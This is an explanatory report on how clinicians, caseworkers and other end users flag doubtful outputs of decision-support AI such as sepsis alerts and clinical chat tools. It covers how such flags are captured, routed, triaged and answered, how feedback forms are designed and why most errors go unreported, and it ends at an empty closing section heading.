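# How end users flag questionable outputs of decision-support AI, and what happens to the flags

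## What is a flag, and what path does it take?

Decision-support AI is software that gives a person a score, alert, recommendation or draft and leaves the decision to them. The output is sometimes wrong, and the person reading it is often the first to notice. A flag is that person's informal report that an output looks wrong, unsafe or unhelpful.

A hospital sepsis alert is a typical example. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt treatment lowers the death rate. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of Epic's patient-record software for hospitals, computes a new score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold chosen by the hospital, an alert appears on the clinician's screen. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the model's second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area while it ran without showing alerts to staff (*Patient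 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). At the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, and counting by hospital stay, the model would have produced about six false alarms (alerts when nothing was wrong) for every true one. It would also have missed 38 per cent of sepsis cases, meaning that no alert would have appeared in time.

Public agencies use scores in much the same way. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) uses the example of a system that gives child-welfare workers a risk score for each case to help them choose which to investigate.

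A language model's draft looks different on the screen but puts its reader in a similar position. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, offers its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Clinicians paste in clinical information and ask for a note or a summary. Staff had shared 135 prompts through an internal application. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) classes 79 of them as clinical, including 56 for writing notes.

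The end user is the person who works with the output, such as a nurse, a welfare worker, or a doctor editing a draft. The affected person is the one the decision is about, such as a patient or a child, who may never see the output. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, and the developer is the company or team that builds it (the European Union's AI Act uses the word "provider"). One organisation can be both deployer and developer. The VA deploys VA GPT, which it built, and Copilot, which Microsoft develops. It can repair VA GPT in-house but may need Microsoft to repair Copilot.

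Mansi and colleagues interviewed nine doctors and five teachers, and based a distinction between output, decision and outcome on how they talked. If a system recommends 30 mg of penicillin and the doctor prescribes 50 mg, the 30 mg is the output, the 50 mg is the decision, and the patient's reduced pain is the outcome. A flag concerns the output, so a doctor who spots a wrong dose and prescribes the right one still has something to flag.

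### Flags and their neighbours

Here, "informal" means that no set procedure determines who must answer a flag, by when, or with what power. A flag can be a thumbs-down, a sentence typed into a box beside the alert, or an email to whoever maintains the software. Several other acts resemble flagging, and one event can lead to more than one of them.

- An override is the user's decision not to follow the recommendation in the case at hand.
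- An override comment is free text that the user enters to explain an override, perhaps as feedback and perhaps only as a note for the patient's record.
- A help-desk ticket asks the IT department to solve a technical problem, and goes into the same queue as broken printers and lost passwords.
- An incident report enters harm or near-harm into a safety system, whether or not software played a part.
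- A complaint expresses dissatisfaction with a service or a decision and often comes from the affected person.
- An appeal asks someone with the power to change a decision to decide it again.

Appeals and mandatory incident reports are formal reviews, which are procedures with set rules for who can start them, who decides, when the decision is due, and what it can change.

A user can flag an output without overriding it, or override it without flagging it. An override may need authority that a flag does not. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong about a patient with leukaemia, but hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol unless a physician approved the override, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. Beebe could have flagged the alert without approval, but that would not have exempted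 her from the protocol. When the output is a draft, the nearest thing to an override is an edit, which may leave no record of the error. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. They warn against taking a lack of reports as a sign of satisfaction, since doctors may correct a mistake without reporting it.

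Override comments are harder to tell from flags, because both are short and typed in a hurry. In *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (2022), Rubins, McCoy and colleagues classified 200 comments on alerts at two US hospital groups, half from a feedback link and half from the override box. The alerts they studied came from fixed rules, not predictive models. About a third of the comments either gave a clinical reason for the override, such as "Patient discharging today", or accepted the alert.

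The flag rate, which is the number of flags divided by the number of outputs shown, depends on what counts as a flag. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers a tool called AI Consult, whose users clicked thumbs-down on 1,069 of 155,450 responses. The flag rate is 0.7 per cent if a click alone counts as a flag, and lower if a flag must include a written comment.

### Six steps, and a way to get lost at each

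The example flag here is invented, but it closely resembles a real episode in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when a sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, following protocol, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart refused because he had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and the fluid could end up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid volume.

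Suppose a nurse named Ruth, at another hospital, gets the same alert for the same kind of patient. A doctor changes the treatment. Ruth then clicks a feedback link in the alert and types, "Dialysis patient. Protocol wants fluids. Unsafe."

Capture turns Ruth's doubt into something another person can read. It fails if she has nowhere to record the doubt. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* and found no feedback mechanism in eight of them. Most of the 40 were popular consumer products, so the share for hospital software could be quite different. Capture also fails if Ruth clicks a frowning face and types nothing. The teams that Rubins and colleagues describe did not investigate such clicks, because they could not tell from a frown alone whether the user disliked this alert or the whole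 record system. Ruth may also skip the link altogether, since her patient is now safe and the next one is waiting.

Routing sends the flag to someone who can act on it. Ruth's sentence might need to go to the clinicians and analysts who maintain the hospital's alerts, to the patient-safety office, or to the developer, and a text box gives her little indication of who will receive it. Rubins and colleagues found that users overriding an alert about metal implants and MRI scans had left comments such as "please discuss with patient." The users presumably expected the scanning staff to read these comments, but the software never passed them on.

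At the VA, the gap was between whole departments. Over 90 days, staff wrote 1,303 posts and replies on an internal site named "VA GPT feedback & discussion", some of which shared prompts and tips. The national patient-safety centre had little contact with the teams behind the chat tools. Its reporting system receives about 180,000 submissions a year but had no category for AI, and the VA Office of Inspector General found no mention of AI when it searched the system. The tools may still have contributed to incidents, because a safety manager may file an event under what happened to the patient, which leaves the chat tool's role out of the record. The safety centre had asked for an AI category in 2025 but got no decision. After the inspectors raised the matter, it planned to add one in a coming update.

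The next step is triage, the sorting of flags by urgency, cause and owner before anyone investigates them. Ruth's flag is about the dangerous treatment that the protocol attached to a sepsis alert. The woman may well have had sepsis, so the flag's likely owner is the hospital's sepsis committee, not Epic or whoever built the model. A hurried reader could easily mistake the flag for a report of a false alarm, since complaints about sepsis alerts are likely to be common where false alarms far outnumber true ones. Users cannot be relied on to make this distinction themselves. The doctors and teachers whom Mansi and colleagues interviewed used "the system" for the algorithm, its explanations and the screen together. Preset categories may help, and people who tried out a feedback form for Frik and colleagues thought that categories would bring a report to the right team. But whoever writes the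 list may not think to include "correct alert, dangerous instruction".

Investigation establishes what happened and why. For Ruth's flag, somebody has to read the patient's chart, find the score that set off the alert, check the threshold, and see whether the dialysis appeared in the data the model used. Because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, the investigator needs a stored copy of the old one. Good logs make an investigation much easier. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperscribe, an AI agent that turns audio of a visit into chart entries and can log every stage of the process. One clinician reported that it had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The team traced the error to vague instructions about who was speaking, rewrote the instructions for that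 stage, and switched to a speech-to-text service that was better at telling speakers apart. The VA could not have traced an error this way, because it had no means of identifying which records its staff had written with AI.

The investigator's findings lead to a disposition, the decision about what to do with the flag. Ruth's hospital could fix the problem by adding an exception for dialysis patients to the protocol. It could explain to her that the alert only warns of sepsis and leaves the choice of fluids to clinicians. It could reject the flag on the grounds that everything worked as intended. Or it could escalate the flag by passing it to someone with more authority or moving it into a formal review.

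Real lists of dispositions are messier. Shah and colleagues, several of whom work for Hyperscribe's developer, sorted investigations into six categories: improvement made, clarification needed from the clinician, customer education, feature request, further research, and customisation for one organisation. They had no category for rejected flags. A flag that becomes a feature request goes into a product backlog, where it can stay indefinitely without anyone refusing it. Shah and colleagues analysed 107 entries, 26 of which included praise. The outcomes they list by theme add up to only 19, including seven cases of customer education and six improvements.

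Teams sometimes also respond to flags by explaining an output better instead of correcting it. When one of the hospital groups in the study by Rubins and colleagues switched on a set of sepsis alerts, users kept writing that their patients were not septic. The team concluded that the alerts gave too little information about why they had fired, and rewrote the text to show each patient's risk factors, vital signs and laboratory values. Clinicians seemed to like the change, but the alerts fired as often as before. Rubins and colleagues do not report how many of the patients had sepsis, so it is hard to judge whether the users were right or had misunderstood the alerts.

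The last step is closing the loop, which means telling the person who flagged an output what the team found and what it did. Rubins and colleagues' hospital teams tried to answer every user who left a comment, and Antonescu, Goodman and colleagues, in *Innovating to Improve Hospitalist Feedback on Clinical Decision Support Alerts*, count acknowledging users' feedback among their system's strengths. In the products that Frik and colleagues examined, users rarely learned even what would happen to their feedback, and some products gave no sign that it had arrived. Speed also matters. One doctor told Mansi and colleagues that an answer to a medical question should come within 20 minutes, and a teacher would lose faith in a system that took a semester to correct a reported error. If Ruth hears nothing, she cannot tell whether the hospital has changed the protocol or nobody has opened her message.

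### Three purposes

Ruth may flag the alert to get this patient's treatment corrected, to get the alert or the protocol fixed so that the same instruction isn't given for the next dialysis patient, or to have a record that she told someone in case the hospital later asks who knew. The channels open to her serve some of these purposes much better than others.

| What Ruth does | This patient's treatment | The alert and protocol | A record that she told someone |
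|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks to the doctor | The doctor can change it at once | Stay as they are | None, unless somebody writes it down |
| Types a reason into the override box | The comment may reach nobody on the ward | Change only if the alert team reads override comments | In the patient's record |
| Writes through the feedback link | The answer will probably come too late | Have the best chance of repair | In the alert team's files, perhaps outside the patient's record |
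| Files an incident report | The review comes afterwards | Change only if the report names the alert and reaches its owner | In the hospital's safety system |

A hospital could therefore receive many reports through its feedback link and have a good record of fixing problems, yet still give nurses no quick way to stop a dangerous order. Even if staff speak up at the bedside every time, a hospital could keep using the same faulty protocol for years, because each objection affects only that patient's care.

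Hart's refusal belongs in the table's first row. It protected the patient within minutes. Scientific American mentions no later change to the alert or the protocol, and the hospital would not comment on a specific case. The magazine article eventually led to a public record. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, added *Incident 1374* (2026) four days after the article came out and a few years after the event. Its editors had no date for the episode and entered the article's instead, so an investigator looking for the score behind that alert would not know which day's logs to check.

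## How should a flagging channel be designed so that people can use it?

A flagging link in Hart's alert could have added the date, patient and score to the flag automatically. The link's design would partly determine whether a nurse in the middle of an argument about fluids noticed it, understood what it was for and thought it worth clicking.

Much of the evidence on how to design a flagging channel comes from online shopping. Frik and colleagues ran their study with eBay. They inspected the 40 products in March 2025 and recorded how feedback worked in the 32 that collected it. Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each rated three products from a set of 12 on criteria such as how easy the feedback button was to find. Finally, the researchers built a prototype form and, in one-hour video interviews, watched 13 eBay buyers and sellers use it to report an imagined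 problem, such as a biased or inaccurate answer.

These are consumer products, and only eBay staff and customers judged them. Five of the 13 customers used eBay's AI features less than once a year. eBay paid for the work, employs two of the four authors, and edited the manuscript to keep confidential information out, although the outside researchers ran and analysed the interviews. Thirteen interviews are enough to find that some people misread a button, but too few to estimate how common that is.

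### The button and its place on the screen

All 13 participants noticed thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons directly below the output. They took longer to notice icons above it, because they read down the page, and some never saw icons laid over a picture. Icons that appear only when the user hovers a mouse or holds down a finger are even harder to find. A few products had a feedback button on their website but not in their phone app, which would matter to a caseworker who reads scores both at a desk and on home visits.

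A visible button can still leave people unsure what they are rating. Participants disagreed about whether the thumbs buttons rated the text just generated or the whole feature, and outputs that mixed text with product listings caused more confusion. A sepsis alert that combines a score with a recommended treatment has the same problem, because a thumb beside it could refer to either. Frik and colleagues suggest labels that name the part being rated, such as "Share feedback on image", and a separate button for each part of a complicated output. They had not fully tested separate buttons, which some of the eBay employees expected to cause confusion too.

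Company guidance that designers are likely to consult is less specific. Microsoft's *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs*, part of its guidelines for human-AI interaction, recommends a feedback control on every item the system produces and lists unclear scope as a common pitfall. Frik and colleagues complain that such guidelines list problems without specifying which buttons or wording would solve them.

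One solution is to ask a narrower question. In a 2022 example, Microsoft's workplace software *Viva Topics* highlighted a term in a document and showed a note that it had identified the term as a topic of interest to the organisation, followed by the question "Should it be highlighted?" Users could answer "Yes", "No" or "Not sure". "Not sure" is useful to an end user who doubts an output but can't prove it wrong, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons have no equivalent.

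Participants readily used the thumbs buttons to report unhelpful answers, but the buttons worked less well for problems that participants considered serious, such as harmful content. Some participants with a serious problem did not use them because they saw them as a simple vote. They looked in menus for a "Report" option or a link to customer support, and some wanted to tell the chatbot directly.

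When the researchers put a separate flag icon next to the thumbs, some participants could not tell how it differed from a thumbs-down. Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs beside the output and adding "Report a problem", perhaps with a flag icon, to the menu where worried users had looked for a way to report. Reporting a serious problem would then take one more click than reporting a trivial one, which is much less tolerable on a hospital ward than in a shop. A visible button labelled "Report a safety problem" might suit a hospital better, but designers would have to test it with nurses.

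### Categories, free text, or both

Preset categories are quick to choose and easy to sort, and free text lets users report problems that nobody anticipated. Most participants appreciated having both. Frik and colleagues recommend six to eight categories, with "Other" at the end, and a text box available whichever category the user picks. When the box was labeled "Do you have any other feedback?", some participants thought it was only for problems missing from the list. A box two or three lines tall made some people think the company wanted a short answer.

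The lists in existing products had a more serious gap. All of them covered the quality of the answer, such as its accuracy or tone, but only some covered harm, bias or offensive content. A few of those hid these categories in a lower-level menu. A user who sees no category for bias may never think to report it, or may assume that the company isn't interested.

Adding the missing words doesn't fully solve the problem. Participants took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and rarely thought of online harassment. Those who chose "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate", so Frik and colleagues propose combined categories such as "Offensive or biased". In a clinic, physical danger is the right meaning of "unsafe". But the combined category would work badly in a welfare agency, where a risk score can be biased against poor families without containing offensive language.

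Participants also doubted that they could judge whether something broke copyright or privacy law, so the researchers added "potential" to that category to show that users didn't need legal expertise. Technical causes can be just as hard for users to judge. A caseworker can usually tell that a score relies on a wrong fact, but not whether the fault lies in the database or the model. Users will therefore answer more reliably when choosing from a list of things they might have seen than from a list of possible causes.

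Microsoft's *Pattern 15C* describes a control for flagging output that is wrong, offensive or biased, and advises teams to consider prioritizing these flags. It also warns that users' objections can be prejudiced, as when people find images of same-sex couples offensive. Categories make objections easy to count, but a team still needs a policy for which ones to act on.

Frik and colleagues recommend making everything after the thumbs-up or thumbs-down vote optional, because a user who feels forced to explain may leave without sending even the vote. Several participants wondered how useful a form with no required answers would be to eBay, and some suggested making the categories compulsory. Both positions are reasonable, and the interviews are not enough to decide between them, because people in a paid session with a researcher watching are unlikely to abandon a form.

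One health system tried a structured form and then a free-text box on the alerts shown to its hospitalists, the doctors who care for patients during a hospital stay. In late July 2024, a team put links to a five-question survey into seven alerts, chosen because they fired often and could disrupt work. The questions came from the "Five Rights" of decision support, a checklist that covers an alert's content, recipient, format, channel and timing. The survey had collected 72 responses by October. The supplier of the hospital's record software then added a free-text feedback link to all of its roughly 400 alerts, and the team dropped its survey. By 18 November, another 458 responses had come in.

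The free-text link brought in more responses overall, but only about one per alert, compared with about ten per alert for the survey. The survey ran for longer and covered alerts picked partly for how often they fired, so this difference doesn't show that doctors preferred it. The work each design created is a more useful comparison. The supplier's link took less effort to set up and maintain, but the team had to read 458 free-text responses, whereas it could compare alerts by their survey scores. Some hospital alerts use smiling and frowning faces, which take even less effort from the user but give less information to whoever reviews the feedback.

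### What the software can attach by itself

The system can record some of what a reviewer needs automatically, so that the user does not have to type it. GovStack's *Feedback*, a design guide for digital public services in general, suggests collecting the address of the page, the page before it, the type of device, the time and a session identifier. A decision-support AI system should also record the output, the data it was based on and the version of the model, because any of these may have changed by the time someone investigates.

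Many of the eBay participants assumed that a thumbs-down already sent the output and the steps that led to it. Most thought a screenshot option could be useful, but many said they probably wouldn't use it, partly because they assumed that the company had a record of the session. If the company keeps no such record, these users wrongly believe that they have sent it the evidence.

An invented example shows what the reviewer gains. Daniel, a child-welfare worker, opens a new case and sees a risk score of 18 out of 20. He knows the family and thinks the score is far too high. The listed factors include two earlier reports of neglect, but Daniel remembers that both were about the people who used to live in the family's flat.

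| What the reviewer needs to know | Daniel clicks a bare thumbs-down | Daniel uses a form that captures context |
|---|---|---|
| Which output he doubted | Only that it came from the risk tool on a certain day | The case number, the score of 18 and the time |
| What the score was based on | Unknown | The stored data, including the two reports, and the model version |
| What he thinks is wrong | Unknown; he may just dislike the screen | "Uses wrong information", and a sentence: "Both neglect reports are about the previous tenants" |
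| Whom to ask for more | Unknown | Daniel, at his work address |

The reviewer can only add a bare thumbs-down to a count, but can use the form to open the two reports, confirm that they concern other people, correct the family's record and have the software compute a new score. The reviewer can also search for other families whose records the software matched by address alone. That search could matter more than correcting one record, because the other families' caseworkers may not remember the previous tenants.

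If Daniel's thumbs-down had carried all the context but not his sentence, the reviewer would have seen a high score, two neglect reports that seemed to justify it, and a caseworker who disagreed. The reviewer would probably have concluded that the tool was right and Daniel was too lenient with the family. Automatic capture preserves the data the software used, but the error here lay in a fact missing from that data. The sentence would be just as useless without the context, because "the previous tenants" means nothing to a reviewer who doesn't know which flat it refers to.

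### Privacy and confirmation

Daniel's form also sends a family's history to whoever reads it. Most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined did not indicate who would see the feedback or what data would go with it. Any notice usually appeared only after the user had clicked thumbs up or down, and some products had already sent the vote by then. "Learn more" links tended to lead to general privacy policies that hardly mentioned feedback.

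When the researchers showed participants a switch for leaving their user ID out of the report, most were not very concerned about being identified, and a few doubted that the switch would do anything. Some preferred to include the ID so that eBay could contact them, and a few mistook the switch for a way to request a reply. One participant objected to sending the session record because it was unclear how far back it went.

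Employees can't be expected to be as calm as eBay customers. A customer who complains about a shopping assistant has little to lose, but Daniel's manager may read his flag and wonder why he ignored a score of 18. Daniel also has no right to be relaxed about the family's privacy. A line next to the "Send" button should tell him whether his manager or the tool's developer will see the report, and whether it includes the family's details. Frik and colleagues recommend putting a short notice there, with a link to a page specifically about feedback.

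After the user clicks "Send", the screen should show that the feedback went through. All the participants understood a filled-in thumb to mean this. They also liked a brief thank-you message, and several said it made them think the company would take their report seriously. GovStack likewise suggests a simple sentence confirming that the user has submitted feedback. In most of the products in the eBay study, users could not look up what they had sent.

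Confirming that a message arrived does little to reassure users who suspect that nobody reads it. Some of the eBay participants saw the value of giving feedback but doubted that product teams would read it or fix anything. After trying the prototype, participants said they were more confident because the form seemed made specifically for AI features. That confidence came from how the form looked, since no team had yet answered feedback or fixed anything through it. The health system with the alert survey reassured users more directly, by sending a system-wide email telling clinicians that a team was reviewing their comments.

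### Help with writing the report

*Feedback by Design* (2026) reports that people rarely give conversational AI high-quality feedback, even in long tasks where it would help them get what they want. In the two studies it covers, interface features designed to make feedback easier led to better and more frequent feedback.

Ebrahimi Pourasad, Saghiri and Maalej (2026), in *FeedAIde*, had a language model interview the user. They worked with an app that a gym's employees use for checklists and reference information. Its old feedback form was a text box behind a light-bulb icon in the FAQ section, and about 20 active users had sent two reports in more than a year. With the new tool, the user shakes the phone while on the screen where the problem appears. The tool takes a screenshot and collects a log of recent actions. The model, GPT-4.1, then offers up to three guesses at what the user wants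 to report. The user picks one or types something else, then answers two follow-up questions, and the model writes a summary for the developer.

Seven employees each reported the same four problems with both the new tool and a text box. Two were bugs, such as a crash during a phone call, and two were feature requests. The researchers lost one report to a technical fault and dropped its counterpart, which left 54. The employees rated the new tool easier to use (3.71 out of 4, against 2.86 for the text box) and more helpful (3.43 against 1.14). Two experts scored the bug reports from 0 to 2. The steps needed to reproduce the bug scored an average of 2.00 with the new tool and 0.14 with the text box, and the description of what had happened scored 1.50 and 0.93.

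The perfect score for reproduction steps came from the log of actions, which an ordinary form could attach without a language model. The new tool also opened on the screen with the problem, while the text box was elsewhere in the app. Because the experiment changed the entry point, the context and the questions together, it can't show how much the questions contributed. The feature requests are better evidence for the questions. Seven of the 13 written with the new tool explained the underlying problem, and none of the 13 from the text box did. But the experts thought the follow-up questions often refined the user's proposed solution when they should have uncovered the problem.

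The study was small, and one of the two experts was an author. The model's first guesses matched what the user meant only about 30 per cent of the time, and each request took 10 to 20 seconds. A report needs at least three requests, so the user spends half a minute or more waiting. Newer models may well be faster and more accurate. A hospital would still have to decide whether to send a screenshot of a patient's chart to a language model every time a nurse reported a bad alert.

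An assistant can also steer a report into the wrong category. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and explain their reasons, but people without legal training struggle to pick the right law. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave 450 people in Germany an imitation social media feed with two illegal posts among ten harmless ones. A third had no help, a third saw one section of German law suggested by an AI with a short justification, and a third saw AI arguments for and against several sections. In both AI groups, the researchers made the AI right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

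When the AI was wrong, 74 per cent of people who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct section, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw a single suggestion. When the AI was right, people who saw a single suggestion did slightly better, at 86.7 per cent against 82.0, though a gap that small could be chance. They were also about half a minute faster. Neither kind of help improved the reasons people wrote, compared with no help.

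The better design therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the percentages hold, presenting arguments on both sides is better once the AI errs in more than about one case in seven. That figure is rough, because people might trust an AI more if it rarely failed. These accuracy comparisons also cover only the two kinds of help, so they do not show that either is better than unaided reporting. The researchers dropped some participants for reporting harmless posts, so it is hard to tell whether AI help would produce more false reports.

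The AI did the most damage when it suggested a section that was plausible but incorrect. An assistant would make the same kind of error if it read Ruth's comment about the dialysis patient and suggested "False alarm".

### From shopping sites to professional tools

The findings about visibility and wording should apply to any screen, since nurses also read from top to bottom and misunderstand vague labels. Attaching context to a flag matters more in professional tools, where a reviewer may need to reconstruct a score from weeks earlier.

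Other recommendations suit a shop better than a hospital or an agency. Frik and colleagues advise companies not to promise a personal response, which a company with millions of customers may be unable to give. A hospital has far fewer users and knows who they are, and the teams that Rubins and colleagues describe tried to answer everyone who left a comment.

The eBay prototype also had an "Unsend" link that stayed on the screen for six seconds, and several participants could imagine wanting it after writing something in anger. But an employee who flags an output partly to have a record of the warning needs that record to last, so it would be safer to let the employee add a correction and keep the original. The researchers' advice to accept only one form per output causes a related problem. Daniel might find out a week later that a third report in the family's file was also wrong, and he would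 need a way to add it to his first flag.

Professional users may also be too busy to give feedback when the output appears. Microsoft's *Request explicit feedback on selected system outputs* proposes that the system occasionally ask users about selected outputs where a permanent feedback control would be impossible, difficult or dangerous. A hospital could ask nurses about a few alerts at the end of a shift, for example. It would hear about alerts that nobody would otherwise have mentioned, including good ones. But the nurses would be answering from memory, and the selection might miss the alert that worried them.

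Patients also can't wait for an answer the way shoppers can. Frik and colleagues suggest including a link to customer support in the thank-you message, for people who need more help. A hospital form should put the number to call above the text box, along with a statement that the form will not change the current patient's treatment, so that a nurse sees both before typing.

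## How often do users flag doubtful outputs, and why do most stay silent?

Users rarely flag outputs, even when every output has a feedback button beside it. In published counts for two generative tools that clinicians use, fewer than 1% of each tool's responses received a thumbs-down.

AI Consult, used at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if something looks wrong. ChatEHR lets staff at Stanford Medicine ask questions about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that it opened to about 7,000 doctors and other clinicians in September 2025. The count of ratings comes from *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026), which does not name the tool studied. It is almost certainly ChatEHR, since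 the researchers work at Stanford.

| Tool | Outputs | Share that users rated at all | Share with a thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult | 155,450 responses | 12.5 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| ChatEHR | 74,729 interactions | 1.6 per cent | About 0.6 per cent (estimate) |
| Scout, a record-search tool at Duke Health | 80,465 tasks | Not published | Not published |
| Dragon Copilot, a note-drafting tool at Vanderbilt | Notes by 1,223 clinicians | Not published | Not published |

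The ChatEHR estimate assumes that 39 per cent of all ratings were negative, the same share as in the ratings that Unell and colleagues analysed from late November 2025 to April 2026. Clinicians in Nairobi rated responses about eight times as often as those at Stanford, but nearly all the additional ratings were positive. Penda had promoted AI Consult heavily, with coaching and a champion in every clinic, which may explain the difference. Users flag hospital alerts even less often. At the two hospital groups that Rubins and colleagues studied, users commented through the feedback link on 0.009 and 0.002 per cent of alerts, though typing a comment takes more effort than clicking a thumb icon.

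### Errors that users met and did not report

Outputs at Stanford were often wrong, so a low flag rate there was not good news. Shah, Ambers and colleagues used an automated method to compare each claim in 719 summaries, from a sample of conversations in the first 12 weeks, with the patient's record. The average summary contained 2.33 claims that the record did not support. Of these, 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at least two such claims.

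If the sample is representative, ChatEHR produced about 3,500 summaries with two or more unsupported claims in those 12 weeks. In more than seven months, users left only 1,196 ratings, good and bad, on all kinds of responses. Some of the unsupported claims were surely too trivial to report, and the automated method also makes mistakes. But when the team reviewed errors from the pilot, they found confused laboratory values and events in the wrong order, which can matter a good deal to the next doctor who relies on the summary.

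Vanderbilt's experience with Dragon Copilot, which drafts a note from a recording of the visit, suggests the same. In *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, Wright, Nall and colleagues (2025) counted 34 help-desk tickets in the study period, mostly about access, set-up, training and generating notes, and identified no safety events. Of the 209 users who replied to a later survey, most liked the tool, but 9 per cent said it had made their notes worse, and some described inaccurate text that needed frequent and substantial editing.

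*Ambient AI in primary care*, an August 2025 survey of British family doctors, found that 141 of its 1,003 respondents used a note-drafting tool, and 32 per cent of those users said that errors occurred often or always. Survey results depend on memory and on who chooses to answer, but people will evidently tell a researcher about errors that they did not report through the ordinary channels.

Flags can also become rarer because the tool has improved. Clinicians gave a thumbs-down to about 13 per cent of the AI Consult responses they rated in the first two weeks, while Penda was still revising the model's instructions, and to between 4 and 7 per cent in later weeks. For the note-taking agent Hyperscribe, error reports fell from 79 per cent of feedback entries in September to 30 per cent in December as the developers fixed faults.

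In *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel describe testing a chat assistant with 28 doctors at a Brussels hospital for a month. They then opened it to the whole hospital, where 1,028 people used it over five months, but the volume of feedback fell compared with the pilot. They suspect that people stop reporting once a tool becomes routine, and they recommend automated monitoring alongside voluntary feedback. Their explanation seems plausible, although pilot volunteers are also likely to be keener than later users.

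### Not seeing the error

Some users stay silent because they think the output is right. This can result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly or to give it more weight than one's own evidence. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 per cent.

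Fluent text may be harder to check than a score. In April 2026, clinicians at Duke evaluating a discharge-summary task for Scout found that the model sometimes misread doses described in sentences and added them up wrongly. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results looked plausible, and that only reviewers who knew how clinicians write up medication could spot the mistake. They caught it before the task went into clinical use, and Duke instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate a dose. These reviewers were looking for errors, though, and a doctor trying to send a patient home before the end of a shift may not be.

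Users' needs also affect whether they object. In Stanford's cardiology department, physicians rejected nine of the ten responses they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. One physician complained that a summary had left out the patient's pacemaker, earlier stents and reason for admission. Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians wanted more detail, while a broad summary was enough for the nurse practitioners' work. The nurse practitioners may also have missed some omissions. It's impossible to tell from the ratings, because nobody checked whether the accepted summaries were complete.

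### Time, fatigue and quicker ways out

Clinicians who notice an error still have to find time to report it. Visits with AI Consult lasted a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 for clinicians without it, and the extra time seems to have been spent dealing with its signals. After that, a clinician has little reason to spend another minute explaining why one of the signals was wrong. At Stanford, residents used the chat tool often but rarely rated it, while registered nurses were much more likely to rate it. Residents' long hours may explain the difference, but Unell and colleagues did not test that.

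People who see too many alerts, or the same one too often, stop giving each one proper attention. This alert fatigue is a separate problem from a shortage of time. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied reminders shown to 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received in a visit. The study measured acceptance, not flagging, but a clinician who closes an alert unread is unlikely to report what was wrong with it.

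An early version of Penda's AI Consult had this problem. Acknowledging a red alert about one part of the visit triggered a check of the next part, even if the clinician was still typing there. The unfinished notes then produced another red alert, and testers got caught in a cycle of pop-ups until the engineers changed the trigger. The team also had to relax its standard for a complete patient history, because the model was raising red alerts over details that Penda's clinicians did not normally record.

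Fatigue does prompt a few flags. About 8 per cent of the comments that Rubins and colleagues sampled expressed general frustration, including "STOP SHOWING ME THIS. STOP." Such comments are useful as a measure of annoyance, but they give the person who maintains the alert very little to investigate.

Overriding a bad alert is the easiest response for most users. At the two hospital groups, users wrote nearly 200 and nearly 400 times as many comments in the override box as through the feedback link. Rubins and colleagues think the override box fits better into users' work, since they have to deal with the alert anyway and have just chosen a reason for dismissing it. Many of these comments are notes about the patient, so the ratio exaggerates how many flags bypass the feedback link. Even so, a hospital that reads only the comments sent through the link will miss most of what its staff write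 about alerts.

Users of generative tools can also respond to errors without reporting them, by correcting the draft and moving on or by giving up on the tool. Errors in the drafts were among the reasons Vanderbilt's clinicians gave for using Dragon Copilot less or abandoning it. A clinician who quits for this reason has made a fairly strong judgement about the outputs, but the help desk receives no report of it.

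### What hospitals know about unreported incidents

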